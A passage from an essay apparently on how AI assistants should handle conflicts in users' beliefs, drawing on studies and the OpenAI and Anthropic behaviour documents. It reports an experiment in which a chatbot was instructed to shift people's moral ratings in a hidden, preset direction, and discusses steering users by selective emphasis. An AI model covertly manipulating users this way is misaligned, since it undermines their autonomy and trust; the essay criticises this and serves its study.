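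A child could die because of the delay. That is a reason for Ana to give, and the assistant can tell her so. But this moral reason applies whether or not her beliefs are inconsistent. If it justified taking her money, it would also justify taking money from someone who had never accepted A or B. An assistant that took Ana's money for this reason would be acting on its own view of what people owe, not on her informed preferences.

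Yudkowsky distinguishes warnings from actions, and would more readily use a person's distant future wishes to stop an action than to start one. An assistant could follow the same rule by mentioning that Ana might regret spending the money, without doing anything with the money itself.

### The fact that the user overlooked

The best argument for treating these cases alike is that in each the user has overlooked something true. Lucia hadn't noticed the conflict between her dates, nor Ana the conflict between her beliefs. It is a logical truth that Ana's beliefs conflict, so full information includes it, just as it includes the facts about Lucia's passport. The assistant can tell either woman about the conflict without changing anything she wants for its own sake.

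The argument doesn't fit Sally well. She may have forgotten her earlier preference for good-value hotels, but reminding her of it doesn't show that she was wrong to want either a cheap hotel or a small carbon footprint. The argument also doesn't apply to anyone who has already noticed a conflict and is living with it.

The argument works for Ana, but it covers only pointing out that her beliefs conflict, not choosing which one to give up. Lucia couldn't tell from her dates which one was wrong either, but she could check her passport, and Ana has nothing comparable to check. If Ana decides that distance matters after all, the assistant can't show her that she has chosen the wrong belief the way it could show Lucia the date.

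People who know all the relevant facts and reason carefully still disagree about whether distance matters, and they have no agreed way of settling it. This is true even if, as some philosophers believe, there are moral facts and therefore a right answer about distance, whether or not Ana can look it up. Some factual questions are also hard to settle, such as who wrote an anonymous medieval poem, but scholars agree that a signed manuscript would be strong evidence. Philosophers disagree even about what would count as evidence that distance matters.

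If the assistant tells Ana only that her four beliefs can't all be true, it corrects a factual mistake or supplies a missing fact. It can add that she must give if she keeps A, B and F, because that restates the same logical point. But if it tells her that she must give, without that condition, it takes a side on a moral question.

Anyone who points out an inconsistency also makes a factual claim about what the other person believes, and that claim can be false. The assistant has to infer Ana's beliefs from what she says. She may have said that distance makes no moral difference while arguing that it is just as bad to insult someone by phone as in person. If the assistant treats this as a view about rescue, the factual mistake is the assistant's. It can reduce the risk by quoting what she said and asking whether she meant it to apply here.

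### When answers vary from day to day

People's answers also vary when nothing about the question has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including how many years of life a transplant would add, how many children depended on the patient, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

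Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time. They did so least often when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and more often when each patient had several advantages.

An assistant could truthfully tell one of these people, "On Monday you gave the kidney to the first patient, and today you gave it to the second." It would be harder to say whether she had made a mistake. She might have been tired on one of the days, or have thought more about the question in between. Keswani and colleagues found that many people came to rely more on the features that mattered most to them, which they say could be a sign of fatigue or of a view becoming clearer. They recommend asking people for their reasons, because it's impossible to tell which from the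 choices alone.

Other participants used many features throughout, and some changed how much weight they gave each one from session to session. Keswani and colleagues suggest that if these people simply prefer to consider each case in detail, an AI system could follow their current preferences while showing them where their answers conflict. They didn't test this, so it's unclear from the study whether people would regard their changes in weighting as errors. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people who actually allocate kidneys might be more consistent.

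The study gives a practical reason for an assistant not to act on its prediction of how someone would resolve an inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each person's choices from their other choices. With one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and weights both varied a lot than for the steadiest group. For most of the unsteady group's sessions, predictions were also less accurate the further ahead they were. An assistant's predictions are therefore likely to be worst for the people whose views are least settled, who may also have the most conflicts to resolve.

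### Which inconsistency, and which repair first

Ana has more than one inconsistency. Suppose she also believes that she must save at least as much for her children's education as her parents saved for hers, and knows that she is €4,000 short this year, but thinks it is fine to spend her last spare €4,000 on a holiday. She is more likely to give the money to the charity if an assistant mentions only the charity, and more likely to save it for her children if the assistant mentions only the education fund. A company could steer millions of users this way without its assistant saying anything false.

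The assistant could limit this by raising only conflicts that bear on the user's request. It should mention both conflicts if Ana asks how to spend €4,000, but it shouldn't bring up the charity if she asks for a pasta recipe. If the restaurant owner asks it to calculate how much to deduct from the waiter's wages, it can remind her that she has said workers should never bear losses they couldn't prevent. If she replies that she has thought about this and wants to go ahead, it has no further inconsistency to report. Her informed preferences can't settle whether it should help her dock his wages, because that is a separate question about the waiter.

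Relevance still leaves the assistant to decide how to describe a conflict and which repair to mention first. If it asks, "If you'd save a child in front of you, shouldn't you give to this charity?", it invites Ana to give up C. If it asks, "Do you really think that distance makes no difference?", it invites her to give up B, although both questions are about the same four beliefs. The order in which people read moral cases can affect their judgments, so the order of the repairs probably has an effect too.

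The safest way to begin is to set out all four beliefs, say that they can't all be true, and ask Ana what she thinks. If she wants suggestions, the assistant can list the minimal repairs, each of which gives up just one belief. One repair is to decide that she needn't save the child in front of her. That option looks grotesque, but leaving it out would mean making a moral judgment for her. The assistant could instead put it last and explain that she seemed surest that she should save the child. Ana can then correct the assistant if it has misjudged her.

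An assistant can also suggest a repair that the user hadn't considered. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between honesty and tact. A more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person one is talking to, might explain when each should come first. This could be a discovery for someone who had thought she must always sacrifice one to the other. But she might instead accept it because it sounds wise and ends an uncomfortable conversation.

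Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from what a model suggested and they simply accepted. For example, if an assistant with a memory suggests one evening that Ana values "impartial concern for everyone" and she agrees, it might store this as her principle. A month later, it could tell her that a present for her sister conflicts with that principle. The assistant would then be pointing out an inconsistency that it had helped to create. If it recorded who first suggested each principle, it could treat its own suggestions as weaker evidence of what she believes.

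Edelman and colleagues also argue that the notion of full information depends on judgments from outside a person's preferences, such as which facts count and which conditions distort a choice. If they are right, an assistant that mentions only facts also has to select them, and could steer Ana by telling her about the charity's successes but not its costs. She can look elsewhere for facts the assistant left out, but it is harder for her to check whether it chose fairly among her own inconsistencies, because she may not know what the others are.

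### An experiment with hidden steering

An experiment in Hong Kong tested whether a chatbot can change people's moral judgments in a direction chosen beforehand. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people and showed them eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each event was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the event again. They spoke aloud, and the chatbot replied in text. Forty-seven of them rated all the events once more 14–16 days later.

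For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event with the person. It had instructions to lower the person's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was told never to reveal whether it was trying to raise or lower the rating. For the other four events, a second chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

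| Conversation | Rating before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Towards a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These conversations were not designed to expose inconsistencies, though the chatbot may have revealed some by accident, since it asked people for their reasons and offered comparisons. But only the person's first rating determined which way it pushed her. It was instructed to make some people stricter by emphasizing things like lasting harm and people they had overlooked, and to make others more lenient by emphasizing the wrongdoer's motives and the pressures on him. It could therefore have led two people to opposite conclusions about the same manager without telling either of them anything false.

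The immediate effect seems real. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which could look like persuasion here because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the discussed events with neutral-topic events that people had also rated above or below 5 at first. Straight after the conversations, only the ratings of the discussed events had moved.

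The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the neutral-topic events that people had first rated above 5 fell too, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger with time, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those given right after the conversations. Judgments about how much the wrongdoers should be punished changed less consistently.

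Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the steering, but this is indirect evidence, since someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is steering them. A bigger limitation is that nobody discussed the events with a neutral chatbot. Some of the change might have come from thinking about an event for five minutes, although that wouldn't easily explain why low ratings rose and high ones fell.

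To find out how an honest assistant would affect people's views, researchers would need another group, whose chatbot pointed out conflicts among participants' judgments and left participants to resolve them. If people in that group changed their views in various directions and could explain why, that would be some evidence that they were correcting themselves. If they all moved towards whichever resolution the chatbot mentioned first, it would look more like the steering in Hong Kong.

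### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Like other companies that make assistants, OpenAI publishes a document about how its models should behave. The 2025 versions of this document, the Model Spec, rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built a product with the model, then the user's. If a user gives two conflicting instructions in separate messages, the later one normally replaces the earlier one. That would solve Grace's problem if she had asked for all six stories on Monday and for 300 words on Tuesday, but it doesn't help when she asks for both at once.

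OpenAI also wants the model to speak up when a user's decision seems to conflict with their broader goals, as with Ben's train, while leaving the final decision to the user. The model may not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis, so it may not raise only those inconsistencies whose likely resolution suits the model or its maker. On questions where people reasonably disagree, the model should present the main views fairly, but it should be accurate about facts.

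Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should consider the goal behind a request as well as the wording, say when a plan seems mistaken, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a business using Claude gives it conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should follow the cautious one. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion, but where the evidence is clear, it should generally say so plainly.

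The constitution also includes a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The Hong Kong chatbot would fail this test because it was instructed to hide the direction of its influence. An assistant that shows Ana her four beliefs could easily pass by telling her why it raised this conflict and what else it could have mentioned.

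Edelman and colleagues doubt that written principles like these can guide a model reliably, because the text doesn't specify how the principles fit together. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model that is supposed to be helpful could give them, refuse so that the student learns more, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The same problem can arise with rules about inconsistency. The restaurant owner's deductions conflict with a principle she has stated, so a model might treat them as a plan that defeats her own goals and warn her, or as a contested moral question that she is entitled to decide for herself. Both descriptions are partly right, so the model can tell her that her principle forbids the deductions, but it shouldn't present giving them up as the only way to be consistent.
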